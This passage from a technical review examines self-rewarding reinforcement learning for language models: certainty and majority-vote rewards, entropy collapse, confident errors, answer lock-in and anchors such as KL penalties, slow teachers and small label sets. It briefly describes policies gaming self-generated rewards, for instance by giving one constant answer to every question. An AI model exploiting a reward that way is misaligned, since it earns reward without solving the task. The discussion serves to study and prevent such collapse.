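| Response length in tokens | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Entropy per token, estimated from sampled tokens | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6–36.2 | 24.5 |
| Index of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |
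| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

According to the appendix, three of the four default runs ended around steps 150 to 170 with near-zero entropy and responses of 8,000 tokens or more, rather than short ones. Either these models began writing at length again after step 100, or the accounts of short and long responses concern different runs. Entropy can be very low both when a model stops early and when it repeats itself endlessly. These three models still solved 13% to 14% of the problems, so near-zero entropy had stopped their improvement but left most of their ability intact.

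Jin and colleagues compared certainty on correct and incorrect programs at step 105. Training on certainty had raised it for both, and the two sets of certainty levels overlapped more than they did for the model trained with real tests. This weakened the reward, because high certainty was a less reliable sign that a program was correct. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite on MATH500, where right and wrong answers were easier to tell apart after Intuitor training. Both findings can be true, since the studies used different tasks and the code model had already declined considerably.

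In their most informative experiment, Jin and colleagues examined whether real feedback could repair the damage. They trained checkpoints from the certainty runs for another 40 steps with real tests. The table gives the best accuracy each checkpoint reached on LiveCodeBench.

| Earlier certainty reward | Resumed from step 50 | Resumed from step 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1% | 12.0% |
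| Token entropy | 15.1% | 14.8% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| Average log-probability | 14.3% | 13.9%, then down to 12.9% |

None of them beat training with real tests from the start, which reached 15.4%. Training briefly on certainty first might reduce the amount of test-based training needed, unless the run that used tests from the start had already reached the same accuracy within 40 steps.

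The paper's main text says that real tests can't repair the late checkpoints, but its results are more mixed. Two of the four checkpoints nearly caught up with their step-50 counterparts and were still improving. Jin and colleagues suggest that recovery fails when entropy has fallen too far. This fits the log-probability run, whose entropy was about 0.08, but not the self-certainty run, which recovered least even though its entropy of 0.14 was about the same as in the two runs that recovered well.

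Average entropy may not reveal the relevant damage, because unlikely tokens barely affect it but largely determine self-certainty. Two models can have the same entropy even if one assigns almost no probability to the alternatives it would need to recover. Comparing the probabilities of those tokens in the saved checkpoints could test this possible explanation.

One larger model, Qwen3-4B, did not follow the pattern. Self-certainty reached 41.5% on the same version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.6% for real tests, and stayed ahead until training ended at step 105. The two were about equal on a newer version. Entropy still fell toward zero, so this is a second case in which falling entropy went with good accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that certainty training "inevitably" collapses, although a longer run might have declined too. The result did not hold for a 7-billion-parameter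 model built for programming, where real tests reached 22.1% and the best certainty reward reached 17.1%.

### Why Intuitor's own runs looked stable

Zhao and colleagues reported stable training with the same self-certainty reward. The settings of the four studies overlap enough to rule out some explanations.

| Study | Model | Training data | Steps | KL penalty | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
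| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 base, 1.5B and 3B | MATH | 58 | 0.005 | $3\times10^{-5}$ as printed |
| Joarder and colleagues | Qwen2.5 base, 1.5B to 7B; Qwen3-1.7B-Base | MATH | 200–340 | 0.005 | $3\times10^{-6}$ |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 115 | 0.005 | $3\times10^{-6}$ |
| Jin and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (main runs) | Code | up to 200 | 0, with 0.005 also tested | $1\times10^{-6}$ |

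(The learning rate printed for Intuitor may be a misprint, because its tests on a 7-billion-parameter model treated $3\times10^{-6}$ as the higher of two rates.)

The length of training explains most of the disagreement with Joarder and colleagues. They used the same two base models, data and KL penalty as the original runs, and almost the same batch size. Their best scores on MATH500 were 51.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 61.2% for the 3-billion one, both by step 60. The original runs ended at 53.0% and 61.2% after 58 steps. Their study reproduced the original result, then continued training until collapse.

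One stable run in Zhao and colleagues' comparison of current and frozen scorers lasted more than 100 updates. But it used only 224 responses per update, so by the 100th update it had processed about 22,000 responses, less than half as many as the main runs processed in 58 updates. The code study also suggests that the total amount of optimization matters. With three passes over each batch instead of one, the self-certainty run peaked at step 20 instead of around step 50 and had fallen to 9.2% by step 103.

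A stronger KL penalty is not a sufficient explanation, because accuracy fell to zero in two of the three studies that used a penalty of 0.005. Jin and colleagues found that adding this penalty slowed the fall in entropy and length but didn't stop it. The training data can't be the main cause either, since models collapsed on MATH as well as on code. Collapse doesn't require repeated problems, because Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy reached zero in Lu and colleagues' run before the end of the first pass through the data.

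The learning rate matters for at least one model. Zhao and colleagues found training stable at $1\times10^{-6}$ but saw performance fall at $3\times10^{-6}$, the rate Joarder and colleagues later used for Qwen2.5-7B. The early collapse at 7 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence for Joarder and colleagues' claim that the failure gets worse in more capable models. A low rate doesn't always prevent collapse, since the code model collapsed at $1\times10^{-6}$. No study of the small models varied the learning rate alone.

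The starting model may explain some of the remaining difference. Qwen3-1.7B-Base declined slowly under Joarder and colleagues' settings, from 76.0% on GSM8K at step 40 to 61.5% at step 200. The version of Qwen3-1.7B that fell to zero by step 80 had already gone through instruction training, which tends to leave a model with less entropy from the start.

Results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still conflict directly. It improved on held-out MATH problems in the Intuitor study, but Lu and colleagues report that its accuracy fell to zero, and the later of their two snapshots is from step 40. The length of training can't easily explain a collapse that early. Batch size, prompt, software or chance may be the cause, but nobody has tested the first three separately. Joarder and colleagues ran each configuration only once, as did Lu and colleagues in their tests of simpler rewards, so nobody knows how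 much the timing of collapse varies between otherwise identical runs.

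## Confident error and locking in to wrong answers

A confident error is a wrong answer to a particular question that a model gives with high probability, so most of its sampled responses agree on it. In the majority-vote collapses on DAPO and on science questions, by contrast, the model gave the same answer to every question. Confident errors can build up on some questions while the model's answers still vary across questions and its average accuracy improves.

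Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, its most common answer is right and has a probability of 60%. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong and has a probability of 50%, while the right answer has a probability of 30%. Average accuracy is 48%. If majority-vote training moves all the probability on each question to the most common answer, average accuracy rises to 60%. But accuracy on the 40 questions falls from 30% to zero, and sampling more responses no longer produces the right answer.

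### What average accuracy hides

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* by tracking each problem through TTRL training. Across three models and two benchmarks, the models solved 44.5% of the problems both before and after training. They could solve another 21.6% at first but did worse on them after training ("degraded"). Only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved ("learned").

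The results differed greatly between models. These are the figures for MATH500.

| Model | Degraded | Learned | Reported accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% → 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% → 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% → 89.1% |

The Llama figures are hard to reconcile. On the problems where the model got worse, the share of correct responses fell by an average of 63 points. A fall of that size on 53.8% of the problems should have lowered average accuracy by about 34 points, and the paper reports no gains on the other problems large enough to offset this. Yet accuracy rose by 8 points. The accuracy scores may come from a different checkpoint or sampling setting. The paper also gives a second figure, 60.2%, for the share of problems that got worse. The direction of the finding is plausible and fits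 the evidence from Wilson and colleagues that votes mostly sharpen a model's answers, but the size of the hidden damage is uncertain.

### Confidence and calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability, about 70% should be correct, and the same should hold at every level of confidence $c$:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=c)=c$$

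We can measure a model's confidence on a question by sampling several responses and taking the share that give the most common answer. In the example with 100 questions, average confidence was 56% before training, and the most common answer was right on 60% of the questions. After training, average confidence was 100% and the most common answer was still right on 60%, so the model went from roughly calibrated on average to overconfident by 40 percentage points.

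Majority voting rewards this change directly, because the average reward on a question equals the model's confidence in its most common answer.

Training against an answer key does not guarantee calibration either. A model that is 60% sure of an answer earns the most reward on average by giving that answer every time, so a right-or-wrong reward also encourages certainty. But a vote gives full reward to a confident error, which an answer key would not reward.

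Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, show how the mistakes in the reward grow with confidence. Let $p_m$ be the share of responses that give the majority answer and $p_t$ the share that give the true one. If the majority is right, the vote assigns every reward correctly. If it is wrong, the average error in the rewards is

$$p_m+p_t$$

because the majority responses get 1 instead of 0 and the correct responses get 0 instead of 1. With 7 wrong responses in agreement, 5 right ones and 4 scattered among other answers, the error is 12/16, or 0.75. If training turns this into 14 wrong responses in agreement and 2 right ones, the error reaches its maximum of 1.

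### Agreement without accuracy on AIME 2024

In *From the Inside Out* (March 2026), Yang, Xia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 with rewards based on either voting or true labels. They tracked the majority ratio, the share of responses that give the most common answer, which rose much faster with voting than with true labels. Soon after it reached its upper limit, at around step 125, accuracy leveled off too.

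The table gives AIME 2024 accuracy for this model and three others, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.6% | 25.8% | 41.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.8% | 7.9% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.5% | 33.0% | 34.1% |

Voting nearly tripled Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to 22.1%, a success by the usual measure. If the model's responses to each problem had agreed completely by the end of the run, it would have settled on a wrong answer for about 23 of the 30 problems and the right answer for about 7.

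The comparison with true labels exaggerates how much accuracy voting loses, because the models trained on true labels were tested on the same 30 problems they trained on and could have memorized some of the answers. Qwen3-8B did almost as well with voting as with true labels, which suggests that the loss depends heavily on the model.

Yang, Xia and colleagues attribute the early plateau to fast agreement, so their method gives less weight to questions with very few distinct answers. This kept the majority ratio lower, closer to the run with true labels. But keeping a wider range of answers helps only if training then favors the correct one, and accuracy on AIME did not clearly improve. Weighting the votes by confidence gave Qwen2.5-7B 23.1%, and adding the diversity penalty brought it back down to 22.1%. The full method reached 23.5%, less than half a problem better than plain voting.

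When Qwen3-8B trained on AMC problems, its token probabilities near the end of its responses gradually became more concentrated until about step 100. This rise in confidence doesn't by itself show that calibration worsened, because voting also raised the model's AMC accuracy from 15.4% to 66.0% in the paper's main comparison. Confidence can rise for wrong solutions as well as right ones, as it did in the code experiments, so testing calibration would require comparing confidence with correctness at each stage.

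### A race between two answers

Lock-in is the point after which training keeps concentrating a question's probability on one answer, right or wrong. The simplest case has two possible answers and three sampled responses. Let $p$ be the probability of the first answer. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates the average push that the vote gives toward it:

$$F=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

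The choice of baseline changes this only by a constant factor.

| Probability of the leading answer | Average push toward it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 0.025 |
| 79% | 0.096 |
| 95% | 0.043 |
| 99% | 0.010 |

When an answer's probability is 50%, the average push is zero and the winner of each vote is random. Once one answer is ahead, it wins more often, and the push in its favor grows until its probability reaches about 79%. Beyond that point the push weakens but still favors the same answer.

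Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, work out how often the second most likely answer ends up winning. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the starting probabilities of the top two answers, and let $\zeta_0=\log(p_1/p_2)$ be the gap between them. If each answer has its own adjustable score and the steps are small, then for two close leaders

$$P(\text{runner-up wins})\approx\Phi^c\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

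Here $\Phi^c(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The step $\eta$ is the learning rate times a factor for how strongly an update moves the gap. The constant $\bar\sigma$ is the total randomness of the votes, with early votes weighted more because training amplifies any lead they create. The runner-up wins if the accumulated noise exceeds its initial deficit.

In the paper's main illustration, a question has ten options and two close leaders. With 8 samples per vote and a step of 0.02, the runner-up wins 30% of simulated runs, as the law predicts. The starting gap between the leaders is therefore about 0.52 standard deviations of the noise. Because the noise scale grows with the square root of the step, the law predicts that the runner-up would win about 15% of runs at a step of 0.005 and about 40% at 0.08. Larger steps make the outcome more random because a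 few early votes can move the model further.

The leading answer usually stops changing well before the model becomes confident. In 90% of 4,000 simulated runs, the last change of leader came long before the typical time of lock-in, which the paper defines as one answer reaching a probability of 95%. After lock-in, the leader is very unlikely to change. With two answers at 95% and 5%, the weaker one wins a vote among eight samples only about once in 5,000 groups, if a coin flip settles ties. In real training runs that continued for 300 steps, the leading answer did not change after lock-in for any of the 1,792 questions that had locked in.

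It can help when the runner-up answer overtakes the leading one. For one of the models, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the experiment's 500 questions. On those questions, early noise could shift training from the initial majority answer to the correct one.

### How shared weights change the winner

The simple law assumes that an update to one answer leaves the scores of the others alone. In a neural network, all the answers share weights. As the eight less likely options lose votes, training lowers their scores, and this also lowers the scores of the two leaders. The leader whose score is more strongly tied to the losing options falls further. Hwang and colleagues call this effect spillover and add it to the law as a shift $B$:

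$$P(\text{runner-up wins})\approx\Phi^c\left(\frac{\zeta_0+B}{\bar\sigma_K\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

The constant $\bar\sigma_K$ is the noise recalculated for the network. If the starting gap is 0.2 and the whole denominator is 0.38, the runner-up wins about 30% of the time without spillover. If spillover shifts the gap by −0.3, the runner-up wins about 60% of the time. Smaller steps reduce the noise but not the shift, so with very small steps the outcome depends more on the network's structure than on chance.

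To test this, Hwang and colleagues trained three models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, usually one question at a time. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Before training, they measured how the answer scores affected one another and predicted the winner separately with a simulation, the corrected formula, and the simple law. The table gives Brier scores for runs whose outcome was in doubt. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. Predicting 50% every time scores 0.25.

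| Model | Simulation | Corrected law | Simple law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.243 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.139 | 0.141 | 0.269 |

On the two smaller models, the simple law did about as well as chance. The corrected law did nearly as well as the simulation, but it applies only when two answers stay ahead of the others. A check before training ruled out 0.5% to 14% of runs for this reason.

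Questions also affect one another when a model trains on them together. In sets of 64 questions, the answer that led at the start won 68% of the time, compared with 83% without shared training. Training on questions that settle early keeps pushing the others toward the winning answer letters. This could make wrong votes reinforce one another across a batch instead of canceling.

The evidence comes from a narrow setting. The models answered with a single token, one of ten letters, without writing any reasoning first, and training used no KL penalty or clipping. The law has not been tested on long solutions, where many different lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer.

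### The window before lock-in

Lin and colleagues tracked that harder case, in which models write out solutions to mathematics problems. Among the MATH500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up getting wrong, the right answer initially won the vote about 58% of the time. By the last third of training, it almost never did. Lin and colleagues call the early period, while the right answer can still win the vote, the "correct-answer extinction window".

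The analysis selects problems that ended badly, so some decline was certain. The timing of the decline is more informative. The right answer made up 41.1% of the samples while the majority answer was still changing often, and 3.3% once that answer had stopped changing. Degraded problems rarely recovered, much as the settled questions in the race experiments kept the same winning answers.

Lin and colleagues use the flip rate as a warning signal. It is the share of recent steps in which a question's majority answer changed, so it requires no answer key. Their method, TTRL-Guard, uses it in three ways:

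1. While the majority answer keeps changing, the question counts for less in training.
2. During the same period, other answers with at least a quarter of the votes get a small reward, so they don't disappear too soon.
3. If a question once had competing answers but now has high agreement, training often skips it.

The flip rate falls when the model settles on any answer to a question, right or wrong. The third rule can therefore hold back a right answer that won by a narrow margin, as well as a wrong one. TTRL-Guard slows lock-in but cannot detect whether the answer being locked in is wrong.

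It still improved average accuracy across four benchmarks, from 24.1% to 29.2% on Llama, from 42.3% to 45.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 57.6% to 59.7% on Qwen3-4B. The largest relative gain was on AIME 2025, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, a gain of between two and three problems out of 30. According to Lin and colleagues, the method works best when the model initially gets 30% to 70% of its responses right, and settings tuned on one dataset may hurt performance on another. Tuning them normally requires some labelled questions.

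### When questions collapse together

Lock-in on separate questions leaves a model with a mixture of right and wrong answers. Ding asks when shared weights turn this into one answer for everything. In the model, $N$ questions each have two possible answers, and question $i$ has a score $z_i=u_i+\lambda v$. The part $u_i$ belongs to that question alone. The shared part $v$ moves every question toward the same answer, as a general preference for small numbers might, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. On average, training changes the scores as follows:

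$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

The first term is the push from the question's own votes. It shrinks as $N$ grows because each question gets a smaller share of the training. The second term depends on $\langle F\rangle$, the average push over all questions, and does not shrink.

If half the questions lean toward each answer, their pushes cancel and the shared part stays still. Suppose chance then moves every question slightly toward the first answer. This widens the lead on questions that already preferred the first answer and narrows it on those that preferred the second. As long as the leading answers are below 79%, a bigger lead means a stronger push, so the average push now favors the first answer and the shift grows. Above 79%, a bigger lead means a weaker push, so the shift shrinks.

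Whether the model collapses depends on which happens first. If every question becomes confident quickly, each keeps its own answer. If there are many questions, they stay undecided for longer and the shared shift has more time to grow. The critical number of questions is roughly

$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\left[F^*/F(a)\right]}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial chance shift, $F^*$ is the strongest possible push and $F(a)$ is the push at the starting level of confidence. Doubling the shared strength $\lambda$ cuts the critical number to about a quarter.

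In simulations with $\lambda=0.1$ and leading answers at 62%, the critical number was about 536. The initial majority was right on 80% of the questions. Below the critical number, accuracy stayed near 80%, so about a fifth of the questions settled on confident errors without collapse. Above it, the self-generated reward still rose to nearly 1, but accuracy fell to 50% because every question got the same answer.

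This mechanism could explain why He and colleagues found that training was stable with 128 problems and failed with 512 or more. Ding tested it only on a small Transformer that compared the sums of two sets of three digits, not on a pretrained language model. A version built to prevent any shared shift never collapsed, and adding a shared shift back caused collapse, which is good evidence for the mechanism in that network.

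Predicting collapse was less successful. Forecasts from the initial network ranked runs fairly well by risk, but they were right no more often than always predicting collapse. In one setting where the theory predicted almost no risk, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Ding also tried adding a bonus for using both answers equally often. The network's answers then stayed balanced but followed a pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell to chance.

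### Rewarding confident mistakes

Tan and colleagues look for the cause of confident error in the rewards themselves. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, identifies three sources of bias and gives a measure for each:

- **Noise** is the average difference between the reward a response gets and the one it would get from an answer key.
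- **Coupling** is how closely the reward matches what the policy's own samples would assign. It is 1 by definition when the policy's own vote sets the reward.
- **Skew** compares how much the reward undervalues right answers with how much it overvalues wrong ones, after allowing for how many responses are right.

In the example with 100 questions, noise starts at 0.32. On the 40 questions with a wrong majority, the vote rewards the 50% of responses that share the same wrong answer and gives nothing to the 30% that are right. After lock-in, noise is 0.40, and every reward error is a reward for a wrong answer, because no right responses remain on those questions. The rewards become less accurate even though the model's average accuracy rises from 48% to 60%.

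Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic problems, deliberately corrupting the correct rewards to separate the three effects. More noise slowed learning, lowered the final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Stronger coupling helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

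Their remedy, RLER (reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards), uses several policies:

1. Each policy samples responses to a question, and the method averages their answer shares. It also gives more weight to answers that a policy wrote with more certainty.
2. The reward mixes a vote with a graded score equal to an answer's average share. The vote counts for more when the policies agree.
3. The method then chooses which responses to train on, using fewer from the winning answer when the policies disagree about it.
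4. Each policy trains on different questions, which helps to keep them different. At the end, the method merges their weights into one model.

Suppose one policy gives a wrong answer in 10 of 16 responses and the right one in 6, while a second gives the wrong answer in 3 and the right one in 13. Alone, the first policy would reward only its wrong answer. Pooling their responses gives the right answer 59% of the vote. Without the certainty weighting, the right answer earns a reward of about 0.84 and the wrong one about 0.16.

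Tan and colleagues report that RLER did 6.2% better than the best self-rewarding method they compared it with, and came within 3.6% of training with true labels. All three kinds of bias also fell. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single policy, although training requires several. But the policies still produce all the labels, so the method can correct a confident error only if the policies don't all share it. If both policies in the example had preferred the wrong answer, averaging would have confirmed it.

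## External anchors and what each of them prevents

If all of RLER's policies share an error, correcting it requires information from outside them. An external anchor is anything in the training loop that the current model cannot alter by changing its outputs. A frozen copy of the starting model, an answer key and a Python interpreter are all external anchors, but they differ in how much they reveal about which answers are correct.

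The information inequality used earlier for sharpening extends to this case. Let $Z$ be everything the anchor supplies during training. Then

$$I(A;\theta_1\mid Q)\le I(A;\theta_0\mid Q)+I(A;Z\mid\theta_0,Q)$$

The last term is the information about the correct answers $A$ that the anchor adds to what the starting weights $\theta_0$ already held. It is zero for a frozen copy of the starting model, while for an answer key it is all the information about the answers that the starting weights lacked.

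An anchor may delay collapse, prevent it, or correct errors that the model makes consistently. Delay and prevention are easy to confuse, because a run that has not collapsed after 340 steps may still collapse later. To prevent collapse, an anchor must make the collapsed policy receive less reward than an honest one, or stop training before collapse occurs.

### The KL penalty

Many of the runs that collapsed, including Self-Rewarded Training on DAPO, already had an anchor, a KL penalty toward the starting model.

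A rough calculation shows why the divergence penalty didn't stop these runs from collapsing. Suppose 44% of a model's responses to a question agree on the most common answer, and 1% give the answer 1. Always answering 1 would raise the average reward by 0.56 and add at least 4.6 nats of divergence. The reward after the penalty would be higher than for the unchanged model whenever the penalty strength $\beta$ is below $0.56/4.6\approx0.12$. The collapsed runs with majority-vote and certainty rewards used strengths of 0.001 to 0.005, less than a twentieth of that threshold.

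A penalty strength of 0.2 would make the constant answer reduce net reward in this example. But always giving each question's most common answer adds only about 0.8 nats, so it would still increase net reward at any strength below 0.68. A penalty can therefore be strong enough to stop the model from giving one answer to every question and still let wrong majority answers become entrenched. The exact thresholds depend on how the training algorithm scales rewards. CREAM's comparison with the previous round's model is a looser anchor, because that model changes every round.

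### Combining agreement with certainty

An agreement reward doesn't depend on the text before the answer, and a certainty reward doesn't depend on whether the answers agree. Joarder and colleagues therefore combined the two, hoping that each would limit the damage the other does. When they added the raw rewards, certainty dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten, so their method converts each reward to standard deviations above or below the group's mean and averages the two.

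If four of seven responses agree and the other three each give a different answer, the four score +0.87 on agreement and the other three score −1.15. A dissenting response then gets a positive advantage only if its certainty is more than 1.15 standard deviations above the mean. A majority response gets a negative advantage if its certainty is more than 0.87 standard deviations below the mean.

Combining the agreement and certainty rewards kept Qwen2.5-1.5B's GSM8K accuracy between 65% and 73% through step 200. Accuracy then fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260. Agreement alone had failed by step 140 and certainty alone by step 200, so combining them delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. One likely reason is that a policy can satisfy both rewards by writing short, predictable text that always ends in the same answer. Also, once all seven answers agree, the agreement scores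 are zero and only certainty still affects training.

Joarder and colleagues then added a penalty called KL-Cov, which acts on the tokens that reduce entropy fastest. For each token, it multiplies the log-probability's difference from the batch average by the advantage's difference from its own batch average. The product is large when an already likely token appears in a well-rewarded response. KL-Cov penalizes the 2% of tokens with the largest products, based on how far their probabilities have moved since the policy generated the batch.

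The table gives the share of peak accuracy that remained at the end of training, with GSM8K first and MATH500 second.

| Model | Steps | Certainty alone | Combined rewards with KL-Cov | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 340 | 0% / 0% | 88.9% / 92.0% | 97.7% / 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 340 | 0% / 1.3% | 95.2% / 97.2% | 98.0% / 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 240 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 97.6% | 99.1% / 96.6% |
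| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 200 | 80.9% / 81.5% | 97.8% / 95.8% | 99.0% / 97.9% |

These are the longest healthy runs that use certainty in the reward, and 340 steps is between five and six passes through the MATH training set. Accuracy was also close to what training on reference answers achieved. At step 160, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.4% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% when trained on reference answers.

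KL-Cov, however, measures movement only since the latest batch. It limits how fast the policy changes but not its total drift, so it is not an external anchor. All these runs also kept the ordinary penalty of 0.005 for moving away from the starting model. Joarder and colleagues claim only that their method resists collapse, not that it is immune. Each result comes from a single run.

### Voting on certainty

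Lu and colleagues had blamed Intuitor's collapse on averaging certainty over a whole response. Their alternative, selective internal feedback or SIF, compares responses at many levels of certainty:

1. For each response, SIF sorts the tokens from most to least certain and takes the average certainty in ten windows along that ranking.
2. One response beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
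3. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise.
4. Training leaves out responses shorter than about 550 tokens and skips any question on which all the rewards are equal.

A response can no longer win just because it has a few extremely certain passages. If no response clearly wins, the model learns nothing from the question.

The table gives average accuracy over 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. The SIF scores come from the last checkpoint, while the Intuitor and reference-answer scores come from the checkpoint that did best on validation questions, which gives them an advantage.

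| Model | Before training | Intuitor | SIF | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

SIF beat training on reference answers on both Qwen models. Its signal can't be more accurate than the reference answers, so the advantage must come from something else in the training. SIF's minimum length, which removes short responses from the update, may explain part of this. When Lu and colleagues compared several filters, one based on length alone raised Intuitor's final accuracy only from 62.7% to 65.2%, while SIF reached 72.7%. SIF also made Qwen3-1.7B worse at school mathematics, lowering its GSM8K score from 88.1% to 83.6%, while training on reference answers left it at 88.2%.

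The responses that SIF kept were only two to five percentage points more accurate than the whole batch, but SIF greatly slowed the decline in accuracy. Its accuracy on the training batches fell from 75.2% midway through training to 71.1% at the end, while Intuitor's fell from 68.6% to 24.6%. However, if every response to a question makes the same mistake, SIF still rewards the most certain one.

### A second wording or a slower teacher

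*Co-rewarding* keeps the majority vote but takes it from responses other than the ones being rewarded. Its first version pairs each question with a reworded copy. The policy answers both, and the majority answer to each wording becomes the pseudo-label for the other. If the majority answer is 12 for the original and 18 for the copy, responses to the original are rewarded for answering 18. This makes an answer that depends on the question's wording less likely to reinforce itself.

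This version uses a little outside information, because a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites the questions and is trusted to keep the answers the same. Training stayed stable on MATH but still collapsed on DAPO. Collapse is still possible because a policy that answers 0 to every question, original or reworded, gets the maximum reward.

The second version takes the votes from a teacher, a slowly changing copy of the policy. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly toward the policy's:

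$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

The weight $\alpha$ rises from about 0.99 to almost 1 during training. In a 300-step run with this schedule, the original model would still make up about 23% of the final teacher. Over the last 100 steps, the teacher would move only about 8% of the way toward the policy, so by then it is nearly a frozen scorer.

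A policy that starts answering 0 to everything gains nothing until the teacher's majority answers also change to 0. This makes the shortcut harder to discover but still possible, because the teacher eventually picks up the policy's behavior. A third version combines the teacher with the reworded questions.

The results below are for Qwen3-8B-Base trained on about 14,100 DAPO problems.

| Source of the labels | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
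|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| Current policy's vote | 78.6% | 50.0% | 11.3% |
| Vote on the other wording | 78.4% | 51.2% | 11.9% |
| Slow teacher | 80.6% | 54.4% | 16.4% |
| Slow teacher and other wording | 81.6% | 53.8% | 17.7% |
| Teacher that never changes | 78.0% | 51.7% | 15.9% |
| Reference answers | 86.6% | 61.8% | 24.6% |

The slow teacher stayed stable on both MATH and DAPO. Its advantage over the ordinary vote is modest, probably because the vote's scores come from a checkpoint saved before that run collapsed. By the end of the run, almost all of the ordinary vote's labels were wrong.

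*Co-rewarding* emphasizes that its methods sometimes beat training on reference answers, with a best score of 94.0% on GSM8K against 87.2%. GSM8K is weak evidence of better reasoning here, because the untrained model scored 27.8% on it while solving 72.4% of the harder MATH500 problems. Much of the gain must therefore have come from formatting.

### A few labels, or easier questions

A small set of reference answers can prevent the damage from a collapse even if training never uses them as rewards. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems, and used them only to decide when to stop Self-Rewarded Training. Accuracy peaked at almost the same step on every held-out set they tried, so the checkpoint chosen this way was also close to the best one for the other sets.

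Such a small set is enough to detect a collapse. With 174 problems and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about four percentage points, and accuracy on DAPO fell by much more than that. But choosing when to stop gives the model very little information about the answers. Picking one of 50 saved checkpoints conveys at most $\log_2 50\approx5.6$ bits, too little to identify which of the model's thousands of answers are wrong. Stopping early also gives up any gains from longer training. At its peak, Self-Rewarded Training had reached about 75% of the final performance of the run with reference answers, and that run was still improving.

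Training on easier questions made the stable period longer. Shafayat and colleagues trained for three passes on the third of DAPO that was easiest for the original model, and saw no collapse. That is about 1,090 steps at 16 questions per step, whereas accuracy began to fall after 400 to 600 steps when they trained on the full dataset. The resulting model performed about as well as one trained on all of DAPO with reference answers.

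One measure of ease was how often the original model got the question right, which requires an answer key. The other was how many of its responses agreed on the most common answer, which requires no labels and worked as well. The same easy subsets also kept Qwen3-14B-Base stable, although they had been selected using a different model.

The self-generated reward on the easy questions soon settled around 0.9. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that this left little pressure toward a shortcut, but they acknowledge that the model could still collapse later. On MATH, for example, an easier dataset, Self-Rewarded Training looked stable at first, but it collapsed there too when training went beyond two passes.

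Choosing questions by agreement removes those on which the vote is least reliable, which are also the ones the model most needs to learn. It still lets confident errors through, because the model's responses to those questions agree.

### Filters on tasks the model writes

A code executor can supply far more information than a small set of labels because it can check any number of new tasks. *Absolute Zero* (2025), the self-play system described earlier, relies on this to let one model both propose and solve coding tasks. In each task, the model works out a program's output, its input, or the program itself. According to *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), an environment checks each proposed task and turns it into a problem with a known solution.

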